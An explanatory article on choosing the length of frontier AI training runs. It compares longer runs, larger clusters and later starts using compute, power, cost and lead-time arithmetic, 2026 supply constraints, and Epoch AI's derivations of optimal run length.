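# How long to train a frontier AI model: longer runs, more chips, or waiting for better technology

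## What determines how much compute a training run uses

A training run is one continuous effort to train an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process a body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A run's length is the calendar time from start to end. For frontier models, the most advanced ones, this is usually two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

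A developer who wants more computation can run the same chips for longer or use more chips. Because chips and training methods improve quickly, the developer can also wait and train with better ones. These options require different amounts of money, electricity and time.

### The stages of a run

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that scored well. The term "training run" on its own means the main pretraining run.

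Most frontier developers publish little about how they divide training time between stages. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published nearly everything about its much smaller Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on half the cluster and another 35 days on all of it. Two short stages, one on selected higher-quality data and one on long documents, brought the total to 47 days. Post-training took the last nine days and included fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

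Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning uses some chips to generate attempts and others to update the model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that when Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained, attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the updating chips were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for them. An hour of reinforcement learning therefore tends to yield fewer useful operations per chip than an hour of pretraining.

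For that model, the preference training and reinforcement learning specific to the reasoning version took about 97,000 chip-hours, compared with 1.12 million for the base model. The leading companies have relied far more heavily on these later stages, known as post-training. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training.

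Pretraining and reinforcement learning draw on one compute budget, and the best split seems to depend on the size of that budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments on small models with total compute held fixed. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because reinforcement learning helped a well-pretrained model more than a weakly pretrained one, which gained little. For larger models, extra pretraining could still beat extra reinforcement learning on a measure that allowed 16 tries per problem. These models are all tiny by frontier standards, so the percentages should not be applied to frontier models, but a frontier developer who lengthens pretraining still uses compute and weeks that could have gone to reinforcement learning.

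### Why developers want more compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one basic calculation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second, despite the similar name, measures speed. Developers want more training compute because models improve with it along fairly regular curves, called scaling laws, that have held over many orders of magnitude.

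Frontier training compute has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report that the research institute Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, an electricity-industry research body. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Erben and colleagues point out that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened because developers now also get gains from synthetic data and from letting models reason for longer when they answer. They still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

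### The compute identity

Four quantities fix the total:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × run length**

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula for estimating their own total training compute.

Peak speed is the rate on the manufacturer's data sheet. For the H100, it is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data to move through memory and some calculations cannot begin until others finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, while EPRI puts most large runs at 30% to 40%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*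 (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning.

Counting the model's operations provides a separate check on the result. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Olmo 3's pretraining, this is 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running at full speed for the 44.5 days of that stage, its chips would have performed about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a utilization of 30%, including time lost to crashes and restarts.

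Now take a cluster at the scale of the largest runs of early 2025. It has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs at 40% utilization for 100 days:

- 100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second = 10²⁰ FLOP per second at peak
- at 40% utilization, 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- 100 days = 8.64 million seconds
- total: about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is close to the estimate for Grok 3, which xAI trained on at least 100,000 H100s. Half the chips for 200 days would give the same total, because the formula multiplies chips by days, provided that peak speed and utilization stay the same. Utilization may differ a little, since larger clusters have more communication to manage. The two plans differ more in what the developer must build and pay for.

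### Peak power and energy

Peak power is the most power a cluster draws at any moment, and energy is the power it draws added up over time. A developer needs a grid connection or generators big enough for the peak, even if the cluster reaches it only briefly.

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but the equipment and building around it also use power. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its data on AI clusters, multiplies the rating by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network, then by another factor for cooling and losses in the building. With a building factor of 1.1, the result is about 1.4 kW per chip. Other estimates of peak load are somewhat higher. EPRI uses about 1.5 kW, and an Epoch AI study of how far training can scale by 2030 used 1.7 kW. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues metered the chips, added standard overheads, and got 1.51 GWh for 1.12 million chip-hours, an average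 of 1.35 kW per chip, which is slightly below the peak estimates.

At 1.4 kW per chip, the 100,000-chip cluster has a peak power of 140 MW. If it runs at peak for 100 days, or 2,400 hours, it uses 336 GWh. The 50,000-chip cluster has a peak power of 70 MW and runs for 4,800 hours, so at peak it also uses 336 GWh. Real consumption would be lower in both cases because servers do not always draw their full rated power.

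So the longer run needs a grid connection half the size, but it uses just as much electricity. The smaller connection can matter a good deal to a local utility. xAI's Memphis cluster, with a peak capacity of around 150 MW, accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

These per-chip figures are for the H100 generation. The chips in Nvidia's later GB200 systems each do far more computation, but they are rated at 1,200 watts. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility draws 2.44 times the power of the chips at peak, or about 2.9 kW per chip.

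### Buying chips and using them for a time

Much as with electricity, the purchase price of a cluster depends on its size, while the cost of using it for a run depends on chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they work.

A server with eight H100s cost a large cloud company about $250,000 including storage and networking, or about $31,000 per chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*. Denain and Wu assume that using a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and the Olmo 3 developers used a figure of $2.

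| | 100,000 chips for 100 days | 50,000 chips for 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Peak power | 140 MW | 70 MW |
| Energy at full load | 336 GWh | 336 GWh |
| Purchase price of the cluster | $3.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Chip-hours | 240 million | 240 million |
| Cost of use at $2 per chip-hour | $480 million | $480 million |

A developer who rents chips by the hour pays the same for either plan, but gets the model 100 days sooner with the larger cluster. A developer who must buy the chips needs only half the capital for the slower plan, but whether this is a real saving depends on how the larger cluster would be used after the run. If the developer has other useful work for it, the cost of the run should include only the run's share of the purchase price, rather than the nearly full price it would include if the chips then sat idle.

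AI developers usually have plenty of other uses for their compute besides final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Over slightly later periods, they estimate the share at about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Similarly, development took 82% of the chip-hours used for Olmo 3.

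### Turning yearly progress into growth rates

Chips and training methods change over time, though everything so far treats them as fixed. The eight-chip server above has a peak price-performance (computing speed per dollar of hardware) of about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI hardware in general improves by a factor of 1.35 a year.

Software progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. It comes from better algorithms, data and training techniques, and is often called "algorithmic progress", as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, with a wide range of 2 to 6. At that rate, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ FLOP with next year's methods.

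Effective compute combines hardware and software in one measure by multiplying training compute by the gain from software progress since a reference date. If the reference date is today, a run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that uses methods three times as efficient as today's has an effective compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP.

Run lengths are often fractions of a year, so yearly factors are awkward to work with. A continuous growth rate *g* is easier. It is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor:

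**g = ln(yearly factor)**

A quantity that grows at a continuous rate of *g* per year increases by a factor of e^(*gt*) after *t* years and doubles every (ln 2)/*g* years. For software, which improves 3 times a year, *g* is ln 3, or about 1.10. The gain after half a year is therefore e^0.55, or about 1.73 (not 1.5, which is half the yearly factor), and the doubling time is about seven and a half months. For price-performance, *g* is ln 1.35, or about 0.30, and doubling takes about 28 months. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, the source of the best-known argument about run length, used a slightly lower hardware rate of 0.281.

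Adding the continuous growth rates for hardware (0.30) and software (1.10) gives a combined rate of 1.40, equivalent to multiplying their yearly factors of 1.35 and 3 to get about 4. Software accounts for most of this growth. If both trends hold, a developer who waits a year can get roughly four times as much effective compute with the same hardware budget and training time.

### Longer, larger or later

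A developer who wants a better model can train it for longer, which requires no new chips. Developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can resume training from them, so they can also extend a run if the model is still improving. A longer run delays the model's release and keeps the chips from being used for other work.

Using more chips keeps the schedule short but requires more capital and power. It also requires lead time, the delay between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. The technical limit is the critical batch size, the amount of data per training step beyond which extra chips save much less time.

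The developer can also start later, with better chips and methods, and accept a shorter run before any given deadline. The optimal run length yields the most compute, or effective compute, per dollar by that deadline.

Views differ on what should determine the length of a training run. One is that longer runs are a cheap way to get more compute, and EPRI describes them as a potentially important remedy if cluster size becomes the bottleneck. Another is that technological progress limits run length, because a run that goes on too long will be overtaken by one that started later with better technology. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* presents a third view, that developers use the chips they already have and mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

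## The case for longer runs: the same compute with fewer chips and less power

A developer that wants more chips has to order them and arrange a building and an electricity supply, which takes months or years. It can instead double the compute of a 100-day run by using the same chips in the same data center for another 100 days.

If the run is still being planned, the developer can instead use the extra time to halve the cluster and its peak power, as in the earlier 50,000-chip example. This option becomes more valuable as runs get bigger, because training compute is growing much faster than chip efficiency.

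### How run length affects power demand

Frontier training compute has roughly quadrupled each year, but the peak power of the largest runs has only slightly more than doubled. EPRI attributes the difference to longer runs and more efficient chips, and relates these trends with a formula:

**growth in peak power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)**

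Each term is a yearly factor, and energy efficiency means computing speed per watt. The formula follows from the compute identity, since a cluster's speed during a run is training compute divided by run length, and its power is that speed divided by energy efficiency. Utilization and the overheads of servers and buildings cancel out as long as they stay constant.

In EPRI's example, training compute grows by a factor of 4 a year, runs get 26% longer and chips get 40% more efficient:

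4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27

Peak power therefore grows by a factor of 2.27 a year, close to the 2.2 that EPRI found for 2018 to 2025. If runs stop getting longer, it grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.86, a year. After five years at this faster rate, peak power would be about three times as high (1.26⁵) as at the slower one. The table below starts from a run length of 100 days and a peak power of 80 MW, the level of EPRI's trend line for the largest runs at the beginning of 2025.

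| | Runs lengthen by 26% a year | Runs stay at 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in peak power | 2.27 times | 2.86 times |
| Growth over five years | 60 times | 190 times |
| Peak power in 2030 | 4.8 GW | 15 GW |
| Run length in 2030 | 318 days | 100 days |
| Energy at full load in 2030 | 37 TWh | 37 TWh |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost of an AI data center, including its chips, at around $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. At that price, the additional 10 GW or so needed for the shorter run would require about $300 billion more in capital. EPRI expects computing speed per dollar and per watt to improve at similar rates, so the cost per gigawatt should not change much as chips get faster.

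Epoch AI's earlier forecast depended just as heavily on longer runs. In its 2024 study of whether scaling could continue through 2030, Epoch AI started with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 72 days to train on a 27 MW cluster. It assumed that the largest runs of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would save a factor of 4, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers a factor of 2, and longer runs a factor of 3. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times the power of the Llama cluster, or roughly 6 GW. Without the longer runs, the same calculation gives 17 GW. Epoch AI thought a single campus could have 2 to 5 GW by 2030, so the longer run would only slightly exceed what one campus could supply, while the shorter one would need more than three times as much. (Developers can also spread a run over several sites.)

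### The forecast for 2030

EPRI assumes that training runs will lengthen by 10% to 20% a year, down from 26%, because competitors release new models every few months and training methods improve quickly. It assumes training compute will grow by a factor of 4.2 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9.

EPRI assumed that energy efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year. The low case is the average of two historical trends. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the energy efficiency of machine learning chips doubled every three years, or 26% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of the leading chips doubled every two years, or about 40% a year. The high case adds a guess that 8-bit training will provide a further doubling over five years.

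Efficiency gains in recent chips vary too much to show which trend is right. Nvidia's B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100, a gain of about 27% a year over two years. Google's sixth-generation TPU is 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e, which came out just over a year earlier. Physical limits are unlikely to matter before 2030, since processors could still become at least 50 times more efficient, according to the estimate EPRI cites.

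EPRI combined these assumptions in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each growth rate from its range, puts the three values into the formula and repeats this many times. In the median result, peak power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.2 and 2.9. Values from the middle of each range give about the same figure: 4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42) ≈ 2.6.

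EPRI forecasts that the largest training run will draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and about 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The 2030 range comes from five years of growth from 80 MW, at 2.2 times a year for the low end and 2.9 times a year for the high end.

Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast training compute will grow. Over five years, growth of 4.9 times a year gives a result almost 5 times higher than growth of 3.6 times a year. The range for efficiency changes the result by a factor of 2, and the range for run length by a factor of about 1.5. As a rough check, Epoch AI also looked at the power needs of AI supercomputers, without estimating run lengths. Those needs had doubled every year, and on that trend the largest supercomputer would need 9 GW in 2030. Neither forecast includes a detailed model of whether anyone could supply this much power.

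A more basic difficulty is that training compute itself depends on run length. The formula shows how much more power developers would need if runs stopped getting longer, but only if we assume they would expand their clusters fast enough to keep compute growing at the same rate. EPRI warns that they might accept slower growth in compute instead. Epoch AI says this is why it also publishes a simple extrapolation of past power growth, at 2.2 times a year.

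If peak power keeps growing by a factor of 2.27 a year and efficiency by 1.4, training compute without longer runs would grow by a factor of 3.2 a year (2.27 × 1.4) instead of 4. After five years, it would have grown about 320-fold rather than 1,000-fold. The difference is again a factor of about three, but here developers lose compute instead of needing more power. The caveat weakens EPRI's forecast of power demand but barely weakens the case for longer runs.

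### Why hardware takes years to add

The larger the expansion, the further ahead a developer has to plan it. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of lead time. The reason is that larger investments run into slower kinds of construction:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
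| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A chip factory is slow to expand partly because its equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then have to install it and raise the proportion of chips that work. For a new factory, construction alone takes about two and a half to three years in the United States, and permits can add more time.

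Long lead times also force developers to commit money before they know what the compute will be worth. Epoch AI expects investors to respond by expanding in stages and checking the returns after each stage. A longer run requires a much smaller commitment because the developer can extend it a few weeks at a time.

Lead times vary, however. xAI built its first Memphis cluster, Colossus, in 122 days, far faster than is normal for a project of that size. Epoch AI concedes that a tenfold increase might add only four months. Its estimate also covers all of a developer's compute, not just the part used for one run. A developer can enlarge its next run without building anything by taking chips from other work. Epoch AI thinks this could keep training compute growing at 5 times a year for another year or two.

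### Construction, power, chips and money in 2026

Data centers have grown about as fast as EPRI's model would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of 2.3 times a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. If each year's run used the whole of the largest site and lasted 26% longer than the previous year's, training compute would grow about 4.1 times a year, almost exactly the historical trend. If run length stayed constant, it would grow 3.3 times a year.

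The records come in jumps, though, and a developer may wait a long time for the next one. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, also in Memphis, would reach the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s in July. Epoch expected no other site to overtake Colossus 2 until October 2027, when a Google site called Goodnight would reach the capacity of 2 million.

On those projections, 182 days at Colossus 2 would provide as much training compute as 100 days at Goodnight. A run that started at Colossus 2 in July 2026 would end that December, and the run at Goodnight would end a year later, in January 2028. This comparison is about as favorable to longer runs as any, and it leaves out the better training methods that the later run could use. It also assumes that one run gets the entire site, which is unusual.

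Construction has been fast but uneven. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that in early 2026 Epoch AI's build times for gigawatt-scale sites ranged from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) shows that by November Amazon's New Carlisle site, which it runs for Anthropic, had more than a gigawatt for computing equipment alone, and Colossus 2 had 946 MW. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. EPRI's forecast of 1 to 2 GW for a single run that year is therefore plausible, but the upper end would use most of that site's capacity.

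Analysts disagree about how many data center projects are late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* covers satellite evidence of possible delays at 40% of AI data center sites, though OpenAI and Oracle denied delays at theirs. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) found that most of the supposedly missing capacity came from early announcements of sites that nobody should have expected to open in 2026. Their own forecast for the sites that the largest cloud companies were building for themselves had changed by only about 1% over six months.

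Knuhtsen and colleagues do describe serious delays at individual sites. An Oracle campus in New Mexico, intended for OpenAI, was meant to generate its own electricity from gas. When the turbines could not get permits in time, Oracle switched to fuel cells. These still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. Epoch AI's November list still gives 2028 as the completion date for the whole campus.

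Electricity seems to be the hardest constraint to overcome. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that a data center's shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, while the average wait for power is four years. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which models the economics of data centers in different countries, also found that time to power matters most. A developer with a 500 MW connection and plans for a 1 GW cluster could wait years for the rest of the power, or train for twice as long on half the chips.

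Chips are also in short supply. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitors could not get enough advanced manufacturing and packaging capacity from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of their processors. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes how demand for it has caused memory shortages across many industries. By August 2026, memory makers had already allocated much of their 2027 capacity, according to industry sources cited in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until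 mid-2027 and sees little chance of supply meeting demand before late 2028. He has a commercial interest in this forecast because his company sells memory, but the other accounts also describe tight supply.

Even so, chip output is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But frontier training compute has grown much faster, at 4.2 times a year. To keep up that pace, a developer must get a larger share of the world's chips, devote more of its own chips to a single run, or train for longer.

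Money looks like a weaker constraint, at least for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the program. Lenders were willing partly because Google and Broadcom agreed to cover some of the losses if payments stopped. Developers without such backers may find it much harder to borrow. The Information says instead that capital has become the main bottleneck, and there are some signs of strain. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was growing by 70% a year, while the cash generated by their operations was growing by 23%. Spending was set to overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026.

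Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counts over 23 GW of data center capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September. But a longer run can give the developer the extra compute before those sites open.

### What a longer run does not save

Making a run longer does not reduce its energy use. In EPRI's example, the energy used per run grows by a factor of 2.86 a year, which is the growth in training compute divided by the growth in efficiency. The 37 TWh in the first table is about a fifth of the 176 TWh that all US data centers used in 2023.

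Peak power falls only if the developer builds a smaller cluster. EPRI expects companies to keep expensive clusters busy between runs, so a developer that already owns a 1 GW site will probably find other work for any chips that a smaller run leaves free. The local utility then has to supply about as much power as before.

Extending a run to get more compute also ties up chips that could have been running experiments or serving customers. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic lacked the capacity to meet demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. A company in that position may lose revenue if it keeps a large cluster on one run for three more months.

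Stretching a planned run over fewer chips avoids this extra cost but delays the release.

The gain from longer runs is also limited. Going from 100 days to a year multiplies training compute by 3.65. When frontier compute grows by 4.2 times a year, that equals about 11 months of growth, and a developer can make the switch only once. After that, growth has to come from more or better chips, unless runs become longer than a year. With year-long runs, the developer would already be finishing models with training methods that were mostly a year old.

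## The case for a ceiling: a later start can overtake a long run

A developer that starts a year-long training run today will mostly use today's chips and methods. A competitor with the same budget could wait six months, then train for the remaining six with better chips and methods. If technology improves fast enough, the competitor will have the better model when both runs end.

In *37* (Filan, 2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Epoch AI director Jaime Sevilla compared this to sequencing human DNA. As he recalled it, one project spent many years using early technology, and a project that started later with much better technology beat it. A reader's comment on Epoch AI's original article describes a closer race. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990. In 1998 it still expected to need another five years, and Craig Venter started a company to do the job in two. The public project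 then switched to newer methods, and both finished a first draft at about the same time. So a project that starts later can catch up with a long one, but the long one may be able to switch to the newer technology too.

### The 26-month rule

Astronomers worked out the mathematics long before anyone trained large AI models. A half-joking paper from 1999, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues), starts from the assumption that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take *N* months on a computer bought today. If the researchers wait *w* months before buying, their computer will be 2^(*w*/18) times as fast, and they will finish after this many months:

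**finishing time = w + N × 2^(−w/18)**

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, waiting one month makes the computer about 3.85% faster, because (ln 2)/18 is about 0.0385, and shortens the calculation by about the same percentage. For a 10-month calculation, that saves less than two weeks, so the researchers should start at once. Waiting a month saves more than a month only if the calculation would take more than about 26 months (18/ln 2) when started now.

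If a calculation would take *N* months on current hardware, and *N* is more than 26, the best wait is 26 × ln(*N*/26) months. The calculation then takes 26 months, however large it is. In Gottbrath and colleagues' example, a calculation would take 41.2 months on current hardware. If the researchers wait a year before buying a computer, they finish in about 38 months, a little over three months sooner than if they had started immediately.

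Waiting too long cancels this advantage. If a calculation would take 40 months on a computer bought today, researchers could wait two years, buy a faster one and complete the work in 16 months, but they would finish no earlier than colleagues who started right away.

*Simulations* (Frenkel, 2012), a guide to the pitfalls of computer simulation in physics, presents the same calculation as a race between two research groups. The group that starts first wins if its calculation takes less than 2.17 years, which is again 26 months. Frenkel calls the calculation "very oversimplified", partly because it assumes that nobody upgrades a computer after choosing it. He still concludes that it is not useful to buy a computer for a calculation that takes several years. Some scientists have also used the rule for practical planning. *Computational Asteroseismology*, an astronomy thesis from 2001, cites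 it when discussing how to build the next computing cluster, and recommends setting a budget in time as well as dollars.

### The optimal run length for a fixed deadline

In *The Longest Training Run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu, Dudney and Ho of Epoch AI applied this reasoning to AI. Gottbrath and colleagues had fixed the size of the job and looked for the earliest finish, whereas Epoch AI fixed the finishing date, *T*, and looked for the starting date, *S*, that would yield the most training compute per dollar.

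The derivation has four steps:

1. The price-performance of chips grows at a continuous rate *g*, so on the starting date it is H(S) = H₀ × e^(*gS*), where H₀ is its value today.
2. The developer spends its whole budget on the starting date and runs the chips until the deadline. The compute per dollar is therefore F = H(S) × (T − S).
3. Differentiating with respect to the starting date gives dF/dS = H(S) × [*g*(T − S) − 1].
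4. This is zero when *g*(T − S) = 1. The run length, T − S, is then 1/*g*.

**optimal run length = 1/g**

If a run is longer than this, the expression in square brackets is positive, so the developer would gain by starting later. If the run is shorter, the developer would gain by starting earlier. The best run length does not depend on the deadline.

Epoch AI used a growth rate of 0.281 a year for chips, at which a month's delay gives about 2.3% more speed per dollar. The delay also shortens a four-year run by 2.1%, so waiting is slightly better. It shortens a three-year run by 2.8%, so the developer should not wait. The gain and loss are equal for a run of about 3.6 years, which is 1/*g*, where *g* is the growth rate. The astronomers' 26 months is also 1/*g*, but with the faster growth rate that comes from doubling every 18 months.

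The example below uses the values from Epoch AI's illustration: a budget of $1 billion, a deadline of 2030, and price-performance of 6.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar in 2022. It assumes the chips always run at peak speed.

| Start of run | Run length | Price-performance compared with 2022 | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 years | 1 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2024 | 6 years | 1.8 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
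| Mid-2026 | 3.6 years | 3.5 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2028 | 2 years | 5.4 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2029 | 1 year | 7.1 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

A developer that saves its money for seven years and then trains for one gets almost as much compute as a developer that trains for all eight. Filan called this "a reverse interest rate", because the money buys more compute the later the developer spends it.

The rate of 0.281 comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, which covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Their price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. The optimal run length is 1.44 (1/ln 2) times the doubling time, so it depends on which processors are counted. Those commonly used by machine learning researchers improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, which would give an optimum of 3.0 years. The processors with the best price-performance at any given time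 doubled every 2.95 years, which would give 4.3 years.

The formula leaves out electricity, which costs less than the chips in a modern training cluster. At 1.4 kW and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity for an H100 costs about $1,200, or 4% of the $31,000 purchase price. One reader objected that electricity would cost more than the chips, but used a $60 graphics card as an example.

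### Software progress and rising budgets

If chips were the only thing improving, runs of several years would still make sense. *The Longest Training Run* arrives at much lower limits because it also accounts for two other trends, each of which gives the developer another reason to wait.

Software progress shortens the optimal run. Epoch AI assumed that a developer chooses its training methods at the start and keeps them until the end, so a developer that starts later gets better methods as well as better chips. The developer then aims to maximize effective compute per dollar. The hardware and software growth rates add together, so the optimal run length becomes 1 divided by their sum.

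For software, Epoch AI used Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision had fallen 44-fold over seven years, a continuous rate of (ln 44)/7, or 0.541 per year. Adding 0.281 for chips gives 0.822, and 1/0.822 is about 1.2 years. The article's headline claim that runs are likely to last less than 14 to 15 months comes from this figure.

Budgets are also rising, so a developer that waits may have more money to spend. To account for this, Epoch AI switched from maximizing compute per dollar to maximizing the run's total compute. The compute used in large training runs had been doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31 a year. Epoch AI subtracted the 0.281 that came from better chips and attributed the remaining 1.03 to budgets, which means budgets grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. With chips and budgets both improving, the optimal run length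 is 1/1.31 years, or 9.1 months. Including software progress raises the combined rate to 1.85 and shortens the optimal run to 6.5 months.

Some of the growth that Epoch AI attributed to budgets came from longer runs. Epoch AI mentioned this in a footnote but thought the effect was small. If runs were lengthening by 26% a year, as EPRI later found, budgets were growing at a rate of about 0.80. The optimum would then be 11.1 months counting only the chip and budget trends, and 7.4 months counting all three trends.

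A bigger problem is the assumption that a run can use only the money available on the day it starts. A developer whose budget nearly triples every year will have a lot of new money to spend during a long run.

### Adding chips during a run

Developers can save a checkpoint, add more chips and continue training. To model this, Epoch AI assumed that a developer spends its whole budget at the start, then spends any new money on the best chips available at the time. It called this "hardware swapping", although in the equations the old chips keep working alongside the new ones.

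Let *h* be the growth rate of price-performance, *b* the growth rate of the budget, and B(S) the budget at the start. Money that arrives at a later time *u* buys chips that can work only for the time that remains, T − *u*. Total compute is then:

**F = H(S) × B(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × B′(u) × (T − u) du**

The first term is the work of the original chips. The integral runs from S to T and adds up the work of all the chips that join later, with B′(*u*) as the rate at which new money arrives. Differentiating each part with respect to the starting date gives:

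- for the original chips, H(S) × B(S) × [(*h* + *b*)(T − S) − 1]
- for the added chips, −H(S) × B(S) × *b*(T − S)

Adding these together cancels the terms with *b* and leaves H(S) × B(S) × [*h*(T − S) − 1]. This is zero at a run length of 1/*h*, or 3.6 years, the same as with better chips alone, because the developer no longer has to delay the run to benefit from a bigger budget. If the run starts in January, money that arrives in June can buy more chips for it then. Waiting until June to start would only make that money part of the original purchase.

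For several years, Epoch AI's article had no case that combined added chips with software progress. Sebastian DeLorenzo worked one out, and Epoch AI added it in May 2026. New chips can join the run, but the training methods stay as they were at the start. If these methods improve at a rate of *a*, they multiply all of the run's compute by A(S), which grows as e^(*aS*). The optimal run length, *L*, is the solution of this equation:

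**(1 + a/(h + b)) × hL + ab/(h + b)² × (e^((h + b)L) − 1) = 1**

We can't solve for *L* with algebra, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. With rates of 0.281 for chips, 1.03 for budgets and 0.541 for software, *L* is 0.85 years, or 10.2 months.

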